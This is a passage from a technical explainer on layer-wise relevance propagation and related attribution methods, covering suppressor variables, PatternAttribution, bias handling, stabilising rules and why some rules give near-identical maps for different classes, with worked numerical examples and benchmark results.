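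The weights do not show where the signal is, either, because they have to cancel the distractor and so change whenever its pattern changes, even if the signal stays the same. If the second sensor registered only half the interference, the model would need y = x1 − 2x2. The suppressor would then have twice the weight of the informative input and receive 80% of the relevance under the w²-rule.

The table shows the maps for the same signal, s = 1, under opposite interference.

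| Rule | d = 5 | d = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −5) | (−4, 5) |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| w²-rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The output is 1 in both columns, but the relevance map depends on the interference under the first three rules. The z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to the suppressor at d = −5, although it seems to solve the problem at d = 5.

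### Estimating the signal from data

Because the weights alone cannot separate signal from distractor, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the signal from the training data. Their method, PatternAttribution, extends a technique that Haufe and others developed for linear models of brain activity.

Take a neuron with output y = wᵀx, and assume that the signal part of its input is proportional to the output. The signal is then a·y, where the vector a is the signal direction, and the distractor is the remainder, x − a·y. If the estimate is good, nothing in the remainder varies with y:

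cov(x − a·y, y) = 0, and therefore a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

Because y = wᵀx, the covariance of x and y is cov(x)w, where cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the variance of y is wᵀcov(x)w. This gives

a = cov(x)w / (wᵀcov(x)w)

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance in the proportions w ⊙ x / y, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Replacing x with the estimated signal a·y turns these proportions into w ⊙ a, so the propagation rule is

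R_i = Σ_j w_ij a_ij R_j

The formula for a ensures that wᵀa = 1, so the shares add up to 1 and the rule conserves relevance.

In the example, let s and d be independent with variance 1. Then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this covariance matrix by w = (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), and wᵀcov(x)w = 1, so the signal direction is a = (1, 0). Then w ⊙ a = (1, 0), so all the relevance goes to x1, whatever the value of d. If s and d had a correlation of 0.3, x2 would carry some information about s, and the shares would be 1.3 and −0.3.

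The result depends on the data as well as the network. If x1 and x2 were independent inputs with variance 1, the same model would have a = (0.5, −0.5), and each input would receive half the relevance. This matches the w²-rule, which is the special case of PatternAttribution for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

ReLU networks need one more change. The weights of a ReLU neuron only have to cancel the distractors that occur when it is active. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated a separate direction for active neurons:

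a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

Here E₊ is the average over inputs that make the weighted sum positive, and E is the average over all inputs. For VGG-16, estimating the directions took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### Does the problem occur in a real network?

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether weights and signal directions also differ in deep networks by subtracting the estimated signal from the input of each neuron in VGG-16 and measuring how well the best linear combination of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, an estimate based on the neuron's own weights removed some of the information in the first layer but did little better than a random direction in higher layers. The learned directions removed much more of it.

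This is good evidence that the weights in VGG-16 don't indicate the signal well. It counts against the w²-rule, which uses the weight direction. It does not test LRP-0, because LRP-0 treats the whole input as signal and leaves no remainder to measure. The test also favours the learned directions, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the criterion it uses.

Kindermans and colleagues included LRP-0 in a deletion test. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the most relevant. PatternAttribution with a₊ lowered the probability of the predicted class fastest, by a large margin. LRP-0 came second, slightly ahead of the w²-rule. The simpler direction a solves the two-sensor example perfectly, but here it beat only a random order. A method that is correct for a linear model therefore does not necessarily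 produce good maps for a deep one.

### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Nobody knows which pixels of an ImageNet photograph are suppressors, so *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses 8 × 8 images generated from a signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The signal occupies the two left corners and the distractor the two upper corners, so the upper right corner holds no information about the class. A pixel counts as important only if its value is statistically associated with the class.

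The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Linear classifiers were trained on 800 images from each dataset, and LRP-0 and LRP-αβ (with α = 2 and β = 1) explained their predictions on the other 200. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but both LRP rules still marked the upper right corner as important. LRP gave this corner more importance than the lower left one, which contained signal and no distractor.

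Wilming and colleagues scored the maps by the probability that an important pixel ranks above an unimportant one, which is 0.5 for a random map. LRP's scores were moderate. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, levelled off at about 0.6. PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score at the highest signal strength.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to non-linear problems. They placed T and L shapes on noisy 64 × 64 backgrounds, generated 40,000 images per dataset, and compared 16 methods, including LRP, on classifiers with at least 80% accuracy. In some datasets they smoothed the noise, so that pixels around a shape correlated with the noise behind it and could act as suppressors.

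Most methods scored worse with the smoothed noise. Within each task the methods usually scored about the same, so the weakness is not specific to LRP. When the shapes also moved and rotated, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all of them. Suppressors may not explain the whole decline. In the task with moving shapes, where the decline was clearest, the shapes were also weaker relative to the background in the smoothed images, with a weight of 0.375 compared with 0.575 in the others.

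PatternAttribution again did well on the linear task, but not on most of the non-linear ones, and it struggled when the shapes moved. This may be because the direction a is an average over the training data, so in a linear model the shares w ⊙ a are the same for every input. Wilming and colleagues had already noticed that PatternAttribution's maps for single images looked like its average map for the dataset and barely resembled the images. In deep networks, the maps can also converge to nearly the same pattern whichever class is being explained.

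*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses the averaging with PatternLocal, which estimates the signal direction from training examples close to the input. On the moving shapes, PatternLocal did substantially better than the other explanation methods tested, which did not include LRP. However, edge detectors equalled or beat it when the noise was smooth. PatternLocal needs enough training data near each input and works best when images are aligned, as medical scans are.

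False positives can have causes other than suppressors. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 0.41 to 0.72 for four LRP composites on networks that predict the volume of the hippocampus from brain scans. The rate for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.00. SmoothGrad can also give suppressors nonzero scores, such as −1 for x2 in the two-sensor model, so suppressors alone are unlikely to explain LRP's high rates.

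### Right about the model, wrong about the data

Defenders of LRP-0 can reply that the model does use x2. If the second sensor failed and read 0, the output would rise from 1 to 6. The leave-one-out scores are (6, −5), the same as the LRP-0 relevances. By this standard, LRP-0 is faithful and PatternAttribution, which assigns x2 zero relevance, is not.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that, for a similar two-input model, deletion tests assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated. They consider this a defect of the tests, but removing the suppressor does reduce accuracy. With x2 set to 0, the two-sensor model outputs s + d, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing zero.

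LRP-0 shows which inputs this linear model's output depends on, while Haufe and his co-authors want to know which inputs are informative about the target. For linear data, the covariance between each input and the target shows this. PatternAttribution combines the two approaches by giving an input a share of a neuron's relevance only if the neuron gives it a non-zero weight and the input also varies with the neuron's output. It never compares the inputs with the true answer, so if a model has learned something false, it shows which inputs vary with the model's mistaken output.

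An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs the map (6, −5), while a scientist looking for markers of a disease needs (1, 0). Auditors often need more than either map provides. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be using sex to judge applicants, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another input. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that relevance on a watermark can look like shortcut learning when the watermark is only a suppressor.

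Checking whether an input is associated with the target on its own helps to tell these cases apart, but it can also reject inputs that matter. In one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, the class depends on whether the T and the L match (both bright or both dark) or differ. Any single pixel of the T is equally likely to be bright or dark in either class, so on its own it has no association with the class, just like a suppressor. Clark and colleagues still count the pixel as important because the class determines the combination of shapes, whereas the class has no influence on a suppressor. An analyst has to know how the data were generated to make that distinction, and no propagation rule can work this out from the network's weights and activations.

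## What happens when contributions cancel or a bias produces the output?

In the two-sensor model, contributions of 6 and −5 left an output of 1, so each input received a relevance several times larger in magnitude than the output's. The closer two contributions come to cancelling, the larger the inputs' relevances become relative to the output's. Suppose a neuron without a bias has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 1.00 and −0.99, which sum to 0.01. LRP-0 divides each contribution by 0.01, so the inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99, which still add up to 1.

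### From one neuron to a noisy map

In most networks, a neuron this close to zero has a relevance much smaller than 1. In a bias-free ReLU network under LRP-0, a neuron's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. If the derivative is 1, the neuron's relevance is 0.01, and its inputs receive 1.00 and −0.99. The small activation offsets the small denominator, so the scores stay moderate.

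When a neuron's two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99, their relevance shares are out of proportion to the neuron's effect. It adds 0.01 to the output but puts almost 2 units of relevance into the map, about half of it negative. If the second contribution moves from −0.99 to −1.01, ReLU sets the neuron to zero and both shares disappear. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that the size of this jump depends on the contributions that cancel, however small the change in the input. Under the z⁺-rule, the first input receives all 0.01 of the neuron's relevance, which shrinks smoothly to zero as the neuron switches off.

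Deep networks contain millions of such switches. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and ran them through VGG-16. The logit barely changed, but 176 of 13.6 million ReLU neurons switched on or off, and 2,785 max-pooling windows selected a different input. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps of three other rules, including the z⁺-rule, changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. The change in the LRP-0 map is the same noise that made the gradient flicker in the barbell video. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) cites work by Balduzzi and others showing that this noise grows with depth.

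The inputs receive the full 100 and −99 when a neuron's relevance does not shrink with its activation. This happens if the layer above uses the w²-rule, or if the analyst starts from a relevance of 1 when the logit is 0.01. It can also happen when a bias keeps the neuron active. With a bias of 9.99, the example neuron has an activation of 10 and can have a relevance of 10. If the software then leaves the bias out of the denominator, the inputs receive 1,000 and −990.

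### Relevance that belongs to a bias

Leaving the bias out of the denominator distorts the map even when no contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron has an activation and a relevance of 10, and the inputs contribute 0.1 to the activation and the bias 9.9. The inputs receive a relevance of 0.1 if the denominator includes the bias and 10 if it doesn't, although removing them would lower the activation by only 0.1. Only the second, wrong result passes a conservation check, because its input shares add up to 10.

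The usual formulas for LRP-αβ and the z⁺-rule omit the bias term. Binder and colleagues, for example, set the biases to zero in the backward pass when they compute LRP-αβ.

Including the bias can also produce misleading scores, because a negative bias works as a threshold. With an input of 10 and a bias of −9, a ReLU neuron has an activation of 1. LRP-0 with the bias included assigns a relevance of 10 to the input and −9 to the bias, but removing the input lowers the activation only from 1 to 0. In this case, leaving out the bias gives the input the correct score of 1.

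Software that includes the bias when distributing relevance can simply discard the bias's share, but then the reader cannot tell how much of the missing relevance went to biases and how much to other leaks, such as ε. Alternatively, it can treat each bias as an extra input that always equals 1 and has weight b_j. This restores conservation and records the bias relevance alongside the map. Giving each neuron its own bias node also shows where in the network the relevance ended up, whereas a single shared node shows only the total, in which positive and negative biases can cancel.

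Gibaru and Nyiri gave every neuron in VGG-16 its own bias node and explained 200 photographs. On average, LRP-0 assigned 92% of the logit to the biases, and the z⁺-rule assigned 16%. About half of the relevance in the LRP-0 pixel maps was negative, so most of the pixel relevance cancelled in the sum. Many biases also counted only because the photograph switched their neurons on. The 92% therefore does not show that the photographs hardly mattered.

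DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in *Not Just a Black Box*, avoids the question by explaining a difference. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, such as a blank image, and divides the difference between the two outputs. The bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out:

z_j − z_j⁰ = Σ_i (a_i − a_i⁰) w_ij

Here a_i⁰ and z_j⁰ are the values for the reference input. With a reference of zero, the neuron with the positive bias rises from 9.9 to 10, so its inputs share a relevance of 0.1. The neuron with the negative bias rises from 0 to 1, so its input receives a relevance of 1.

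| Treatment of the bias | Share of the inputs (inputs 0.1, bias 9.9) | Share of the input (input 10, bias −9) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | 10 | 1 |
| Discarded or given its own node | 0.1 | 10 |
| Reference input of zero | 0.1 | 1 |
| *Actual effect of removing the inputs* | *0.1* | *1* |

DeepLIFT matches the actual effect in both cases, but its scores depend on the reference. With a black reference image, every black pixel scores zero, even if those pixels form the object.

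### What the stabilising rules cost

The next table returns to the neuron with contributions of 1.00 and −0.99 and a relevance of 1.

| Rule | First input (+1.00) | Second input (−0.99) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 10 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
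| z⁺-rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-ε reduces the scores by discarding relevance. To bring them below 1, it has to discard 99% of the neuron's relevance, and this loss falls mainly on neurons with small sums (see the section on small weights). Some papers print the rule with a plain + ε, which is meant to keep the denominator away from zero but can do the opposite when z is negative. If z is −0.01 and ε is 0.01, the denominator is zero.

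LRP-γ preserves the total relevance but gives less weight to evidence against the prediction. At γ = 10, the second input receives a relevance of −0.10, although its contribution almost cancelled that of the first.

In a bias-free ReLU network, raising γ always moves the denominator away from zero, because an active neuron has more positive than negative input. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions, such as GELU, that also let neurons with negative sums pass on a signal. For these neurons, a moderate γ can be worse than none, because it can cause a cancellation that was not there before. If the contributions are 1 and −20, LRP-0 divides by −19, which causes no problem. LRP-γ multiplies the positive contribution by 1 + γ, so the denominator is zero at γ = 19. At γ = 18.9 the shares are −199 and 200, and at γ = 400 they are 1.05 and −0.05.

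Because LRP-αβ normalises positive and negative contributions separately, cancellation between them cannot inflate the scores, but the rule also does not account for how large each total is. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive and negative shares are 2 and −1 whether the negative contribution is −0.99 or −0.001.

### Neurons whose contributions all have one sign

As the first worked network showed, LRP-αβ with β above zero fails to conserve relevance at a neuron whose contributions are all positive. Gibaru and Nyiri trace the error through another small network. Leaving out one inactive neuron, it is

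h = ReLU(−x1 + x2 + 1)

y = 2h + x1

For the input (−2, 1), h = 4 and y = 6. At the output, h contributes 8 and x1 contributes −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, h receives 2 × 6 = 12 and x1 receives −6.

The contributions to h are 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and 1 from the bias. None is negative, so the negative fraction is undefined. Software usually drops it, and h then passes on 24 instead of 12. x1 receives 12 from h and −6 from the output, which sum to 6. x2 and the bias receive 6 each, so the total is 18, three times the output.

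Their repair, LRPN, lets α and β vary from neuron to neuron. It uses the chosen values if a neuron has contributions of both signs, and otherwise divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions of the one sign present. The 12 units of relevance at h then split into 6, 3 and 3. The final scores are 0 for x1, 3 for x2 and 3 for the bias, which add up to 6.

The same repair helps the z⁺-rule, which loses relevance wherever a neuron has no positive contributions. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden activations can be positive or negative, the z⁺-rule lost 45% of the logit in the median photograph. LRPN with α = 1 and β = 0 conserved the logit.

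Conservation did not make the maps more faithful on VGG-16. Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. LRPN (α = 2, β = 1) and the plain z⁺-rule both scored 0.431. LRP-0 scored 0.053, barely above a random map. LRPN did place slightly more of its relevance on the animal in pet photographs, 85.5% compared with 81.6%.

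LRPN also leaves a discontinuity. Contributions of 4 and 0.001 give shares of almost exactly 1 and 0, but if the second contribution changes to −0.001, the shares become 2 and −1. The negligible input gets a large negative share because it is the only negative one. In a variant of their small network, Gibaru and Nyiri show that the scores jump from (6, 2, 2) to (22, −16, 4) when a neuron introduces the first negative contribution.

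Another version of LRPN sets the weights from each neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. It had the best faithfulness score on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.249 compared with 0.216 for LRPN with α = 1 and β = 0, and scored slightly lower than the z⁺-rule on VGG-16. When the weights lie between 0 and 1, as they do on VGG-16, this version also gives positive relevance to negative contributions, so its map shows which inputs were involved but not whether they raised or lowered the network's output.

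### Avoiding the division altogether

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take a more radical approach and remove the sum from the denominator. In a fully connected layer, their rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / M_j) R_j

where M_j is the number of inputs to neuron j. The neuron with contributions of 1.00 and −0.99 passes on 0.5 and −0.495. No setting needs tuning, and small sums cause no trouble, except at the skip connections of residual networks, where some division remains.

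The rule gives up conservation, though Nyiri and Gibaru describe it as holding up to a multiplicative factor. That factor differs between neurons, so the proportions in the map change. Suppose inputs of 10 and 1 each feed their own hidden neuron with a weight of 1, and the output is the sum of the two neurons, 11. The inputs account for 91% and 9% of the output. Relative LRP multiplies by the contribution at the output and again at the hidden layer, so the scores have a ratio of 100 to 1, or 99% and 1%. Another layer of the same kind would make the ratio 1,000 to 1, so strong signals increasingly dominate weak ones as depth grows.

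The evidence for Relative LRP is mostly visual. Nyiri and Gibaru first trained a small network to 91% validation accuracy on images of handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. The pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest did not isolate the digits well, and LRP-0 also performed poorly on VGG-16. They report that Relative LRP picks out relevant pixels better than existing rules in tests on a simple convolutional network, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. In 2026 they returned to rules that conserve relevance exactly, and their comparison on VGG-16 did not include Relative LRP.

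### How large can the scores get?

Binder and colleagues derived limits on the scores for a starting relevance of 1. Under the z⁺-rule, the scores in any layer are never negative and sum to at most 1. Under LRP-αβ with β above zero, the gap between the largest possible positive total and the lowest possible negative total after n layers is

2ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

Neither limit depends on the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient multiplies the sizes of the weights in all the layers. But the limit for LRP-αβ is very loose. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, it is 786,432, while Gibaru and Nyiri's limit for LRPN, (α + β)ⁿ times the output, gives 59,049. In their test of these settings on ConvNeXt-Tiny, the absolute scores summed to 21 times the logit for the median photograph.

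For LRP-γ, the limit holds only if γ is large enough. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. The proof requires γ to be above 1 and √γ to be greater than N/P at every neuron that has positive contributions. A neuron with contributions of 1 and −20, for example, would require γ > 400. A single neuron whose negative contributions far outweigh its positive ones can therefore require a γ so large that the rule is almost the z⁺-rule everywhere.

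The limits matter to analysts who average maps over many altered copies of an image, because the average stabilises with fewer copies when the scores have a narrower range. Binder and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they averaged the maps from two separate sets of up to 100 copies with added noise or changed colours, then measured the distance between the two averages.

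Binder and colleagues presented a revised version at the CVPR conference in June 2026, with an automatically tuned rule called lifted-γ. The table shows results from the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, using γ = 100 and 100 copies with changed colours. The maps were scaled to equal length, and each number is the median distance for the squared gradient divided by the median distance for the LRP rule. A ratio above 1 means the LRP averages agree better than the gradient averages.

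| Network | LRP-γ | Lifted-γ | LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-Tiny | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

On SwinV2-Tiny, a transformer for images, lifted-γ is more than twice as stable as the gradient, while the rule it modifies is about ten times less stable than the gradient. On EfficientNet, lifted-γ improves stability but still does worse than the gradient. Without the scaling, the ratios for lifted-γ on SwinV2-Tiny exceed 250,000, mostly because gradients and relevance scores have different units.

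The results for plain LRP-γ need caution because they differ widely between sources. For EfficientNet with added noise, γ = 100 and no scaling, the 2025 preprint gives ratios of about 1,500 to 2,100, while the 2026 supplement gives 0.1 to 0.2. This difference suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

A stable map can still be unfaithful, since a map that ignored the image would be perfectly stable. The deletion curves in the supplement do show that faithfulness suffers when γ is too low or β is too high. In the supplement's SwinV2-Tiny example, a photograph of a tricycle, γ = 10 is too low for plain LRP-γ and γ = 1,000 is suitable, while lifted-γ works at 10. At γ = 1,000, LRP-γ nearly equals the z⁺-rule, which passes on only positive contributions, and such rules tend to produce the same map for every class.

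## Why can the map stay the same when a different class is explained?

To explain a different class, an analyst changes only the relevance at the output layer. LRP then passes this relevance down in shares computed from the weights and activations, which are the same for all classes. The choice of class therefore affects the map only through the relevance at the output, and each layer can weaken that effect.

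Under the z⁺-rule, almost no information about the explained class may be left at the input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) compares the rule's maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image, using VGG-16. Both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one was subtracted from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures its total absolute size, was 0.000371.

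### One matrix per layer

The shares that one layer passes to the next form a matrix Z, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower neuron. One step of LRP multiplies the relevance by this matrix, and the whole backward pass is a product:

R_input = Z_1 Z_2 … Z_n R_output

Under the z⁺-rule, no entry in a layer's relevance propagation matrix is negative. Without biases, each column also sums to 1, because a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives.

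Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

Z = [[0.6, 0.3], [0.4, 0.7]]

The first upper neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 40% to the second. The second upper neuron passes 30% to the first lower neuron and 70% to the second. The explanation starts from (1, 0) for class 1 and from (0, 1) for class 2.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Difference in each entry |
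|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) | 0.0024 |

The difference shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer because the columns overlap. Each upper neuron sends at least 30% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and at least 40% to the second. This 70% is split the same way for both classes, so only the other 30% can differ. With more layers, both maps approach (3/7, 4/7).

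A matrix that sends every starting vector in the same direction has rank 1. It can be written as C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, so that

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The starting vector v affects only the number γᵀv, which scales the map and can reverse its sign. Normalising the heatmap removes the scaling.

### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues proved that if a sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size approaches a limit, their product converges to a rank-1 matrix unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row is non-zero in both, which here means that two upper neurons share no positive contributor.

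The proof tracks the widest angle between the columns of the product. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix produces new columns, each a sum of the old ones with non-negative weights, so the new columns all lie inside the old cone. Under the conditions of the theorem, the cone narrows to a single line. In the example, the angle between the two relevance vectors falls from 90° to 33°, 10° and 3° in the first three layers. A negative entry could move a column outside the cone, so the proof does not cover rules with negative shares.

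The theorem concerns infinitely many matrices, but networks have a finite number of layers. For the z⁺-rule, the overlap argument covers finitely many layers. If every column sums to 1 and two starting vectors have the same total, each layer multiplies their absolute difference by at most 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two columns. The argument also shows that the z⁺-rule does not need an exclusion made in the last lines of the proof, which rule out columns with a single non-zero entry although the theorem does not mention them. For example, if a layer's columns are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), their overlap is 0.5 and the layer halves the difference.

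Convergence can be fast enough to matter in practice. Sixt and colleagues multiplied together random non-negative matrices sized like VGG-16's layers. After about seven multiplications, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error, even when half of the matrices' entries were zero.

### When identical maps are wrong

Nearly identical maps for two classes can be correct. Suppose the weights in the two-neuron network equal the shares in Z and both inputs are 1. After five layers, the class scores are 0.430x1 + 0.570x2 and 0.428x1 + 0.572x2. Both scores depend on the inputs in almost the same way, and LRP-0 gives the same maps as the z⁺-rule.

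This changes when there are negative weights. Consider a network with three layers, each of which computes

h1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3)

h2 = ReLU(−a1 + a2 + a3)

h3 = ReLU(a1 − a2 + a3)

The third layer's neurons are the scores for three classes. For the input (1, 1, 1), every activation and every score is 1.

| Method | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) |
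| LRP-0 | (−5, 3, 3) | (3, −5, 3) |
| Leave-one-out scores | (−3, 1, 1) | (1, −3, 1) |

Removing x1 raises the score of class 1 from 1 to 4 and lowers the score of class 2 from 1 to 0. LRP-0 exaggerates these effects but gets their signs right. The z⁺-rule marks x1 as evidence for both classes. If three more layers of the same kind follow, the z⁺-rule's maps become (0.344, 0.328, 0.328) and (0.328, 0.344, 0.328), which would look the same on a screen. Each layer halves the difference between the two classes' maps under the z⁺-rule and doubles it under LRP-0.

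### Measuring convergence in trained networks

To test real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set down separately. They compared the two results at each layer by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They call this test cosine similarity convergence. If the similarity approaches 1, the starting relevance no longer affects the direction of the result.

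They ran the test on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image. Besides several versions of LRP, they tested PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, and methods such as Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it goes back through the layers.

Every modified method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Sixt and colleagues class LRP-0 with the gradient methods because it equals gradient × input. The z⁺-rule was among the fastest to converge. Even on the CIFAR-10 network, which has only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, its median similarity exceeded 0.999999. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it produces negative relevance. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still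 considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

In convolutional layers, the test compares the vectors separately at each location in the image. Two maps could therefore score 1 at every location and still highlight different parts of the picture. The random-logit test can detect such differences because it compares whole maps, one for the correct class and one for a class chosen at random. Sixt and colleagues measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. So even methods that respond to the class give partly similar maps, as expected if both classes depend on the same edges and shapes.

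Six years later, Gibaru and Nyiri obtained a similar result with a different measure. On 50 photographs, they computed the rank correlation of the absolute relevance scores between the maps for the two classes that VGG-16 ranked highest. The correlation was 1.00 for both the z⁺-rule and their conserving version of LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, so the pixels came in practically the same order for both classes. For LRP-0 it was 0.76. The two top classes may well be similar animals. That similarity would raise all three correlations, but it cannot explain the gap between the rules.

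The contrast is sharper when the second class is unlikely. *There and Back Again* (2020) compares VGG-16 maps for the most and least likely classes. For Grad-CAM and gradient methods that keep the signs when summing over channels, the two maps were negatively correlated, so regions with high scores for one class tended to have low scores for the other.

However, an average difference between maps can hide the problem. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), Deep Taylor Decomposition produced almost the same map for two classes on some ImageNet images. On others, the map was entirely zero for a class with a negative logit and ordinary for the other class. A blank map differs greatly from an ordinary one, but this difference does not show which inputs distinguish the classes. Anyone who runs this test should therefore report blank maps separately.

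These results can be reconciled with the deletion test described earlier, in which the z⁺-rule scored far higher than LRP-0 on the same network. The photographs in such tests usually show one main object, so a map that covers the object will do well whether or not it would change for another class. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem also went unnoticed for so long because standard datasets show a single class per image. They add that it may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features may be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate, which makes the scans a much easier test than a photograph of a cat next to a dog.

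### Why some negative relevance is not enough

LRP-αβ with β = 1 converges even though it produces negative relevance, which Sixt and colleagues conclude is crucial for avoiding convergence.

Suppose each neuron has n contributions of equal size, half of them positive and half negative, in a random pattern. LRP-αβ gives each positive contributor a share of 2α/n and each negative one a share of −2β/n. Since α − β = 1, every share equals

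1/n ± (α + β)/n

Only the second term depends on the class, because the first is the same for all upper neurons. A lower neuron receives the second term from many upper neurons with random signs, so most of it cancels. Each layer therefore multiplies the class-dependent part, relative to the first term, by about (α + β)/√n.

For n = 256, this factor is 1/16 for the z⁺-rule, 3/16 for α = 2 and β = 1, and 9/16 for α = 5 and β = 4. For n = 64, the last figure rises to 9/8, so the difference between classes grows. Real layers are less regular, but the calculation fits the weaker convergence at α = 5 and β = 4. It also roughly agrees with simulations by Sixt and colleagues, in which random matrices with some negative entries still converged as long as β was below 4.

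The same calculation shows why LRP-0 differs. As Gibaru and Nyiri point out, LRP-0 is a version of LRP-αβ whose settings vary from neuron to neuron. If P and N are the sizes of a neuron's positive and negative totals, then

α = P / (P − N) and β = N / (P − N)

When the signs are random, P − N is typically about √n times smaller than P + N, so α + β is about √n, which offsets the √n in the factor above. The small denominators that cause LRP-0's extreme scores therefore also keep its maps for different classes distinct.

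### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT keeps separate accounts of positive and negative relevance, r⁺ and r⁻, and each can feed the other. For inputs that increased relative to the reference, the positive account in the layer below is

r⁺_lower = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺ + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The second term is positive because it multiplies two negative quantities. It represents an input that helps the class by suppressing a neuron that counts against it. The z⁺-rule drops both negative links, so it leaves out this evidence.

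To check that the mixing matters, Sixt and colleagues removed it from DeepLIFT by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. Positive and negative relevance then follow separate chains of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative, and so is the product of any two matrices in the negative chain, so both chains should converge. The modified DeepLIFT did converge, about as quickly as the z⁺-rule. In the first layers of ResNet-50, numerical instability pushed its cosine similarity to 0, so the result is not informative there.

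This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in whether positive and negative relevance mix. LRP-αβ with β above zero also lets negative relevance become positive, but its normalisation makes this effect too weak to prevent convergence at the usual settings.

### Where the theorem does not reach

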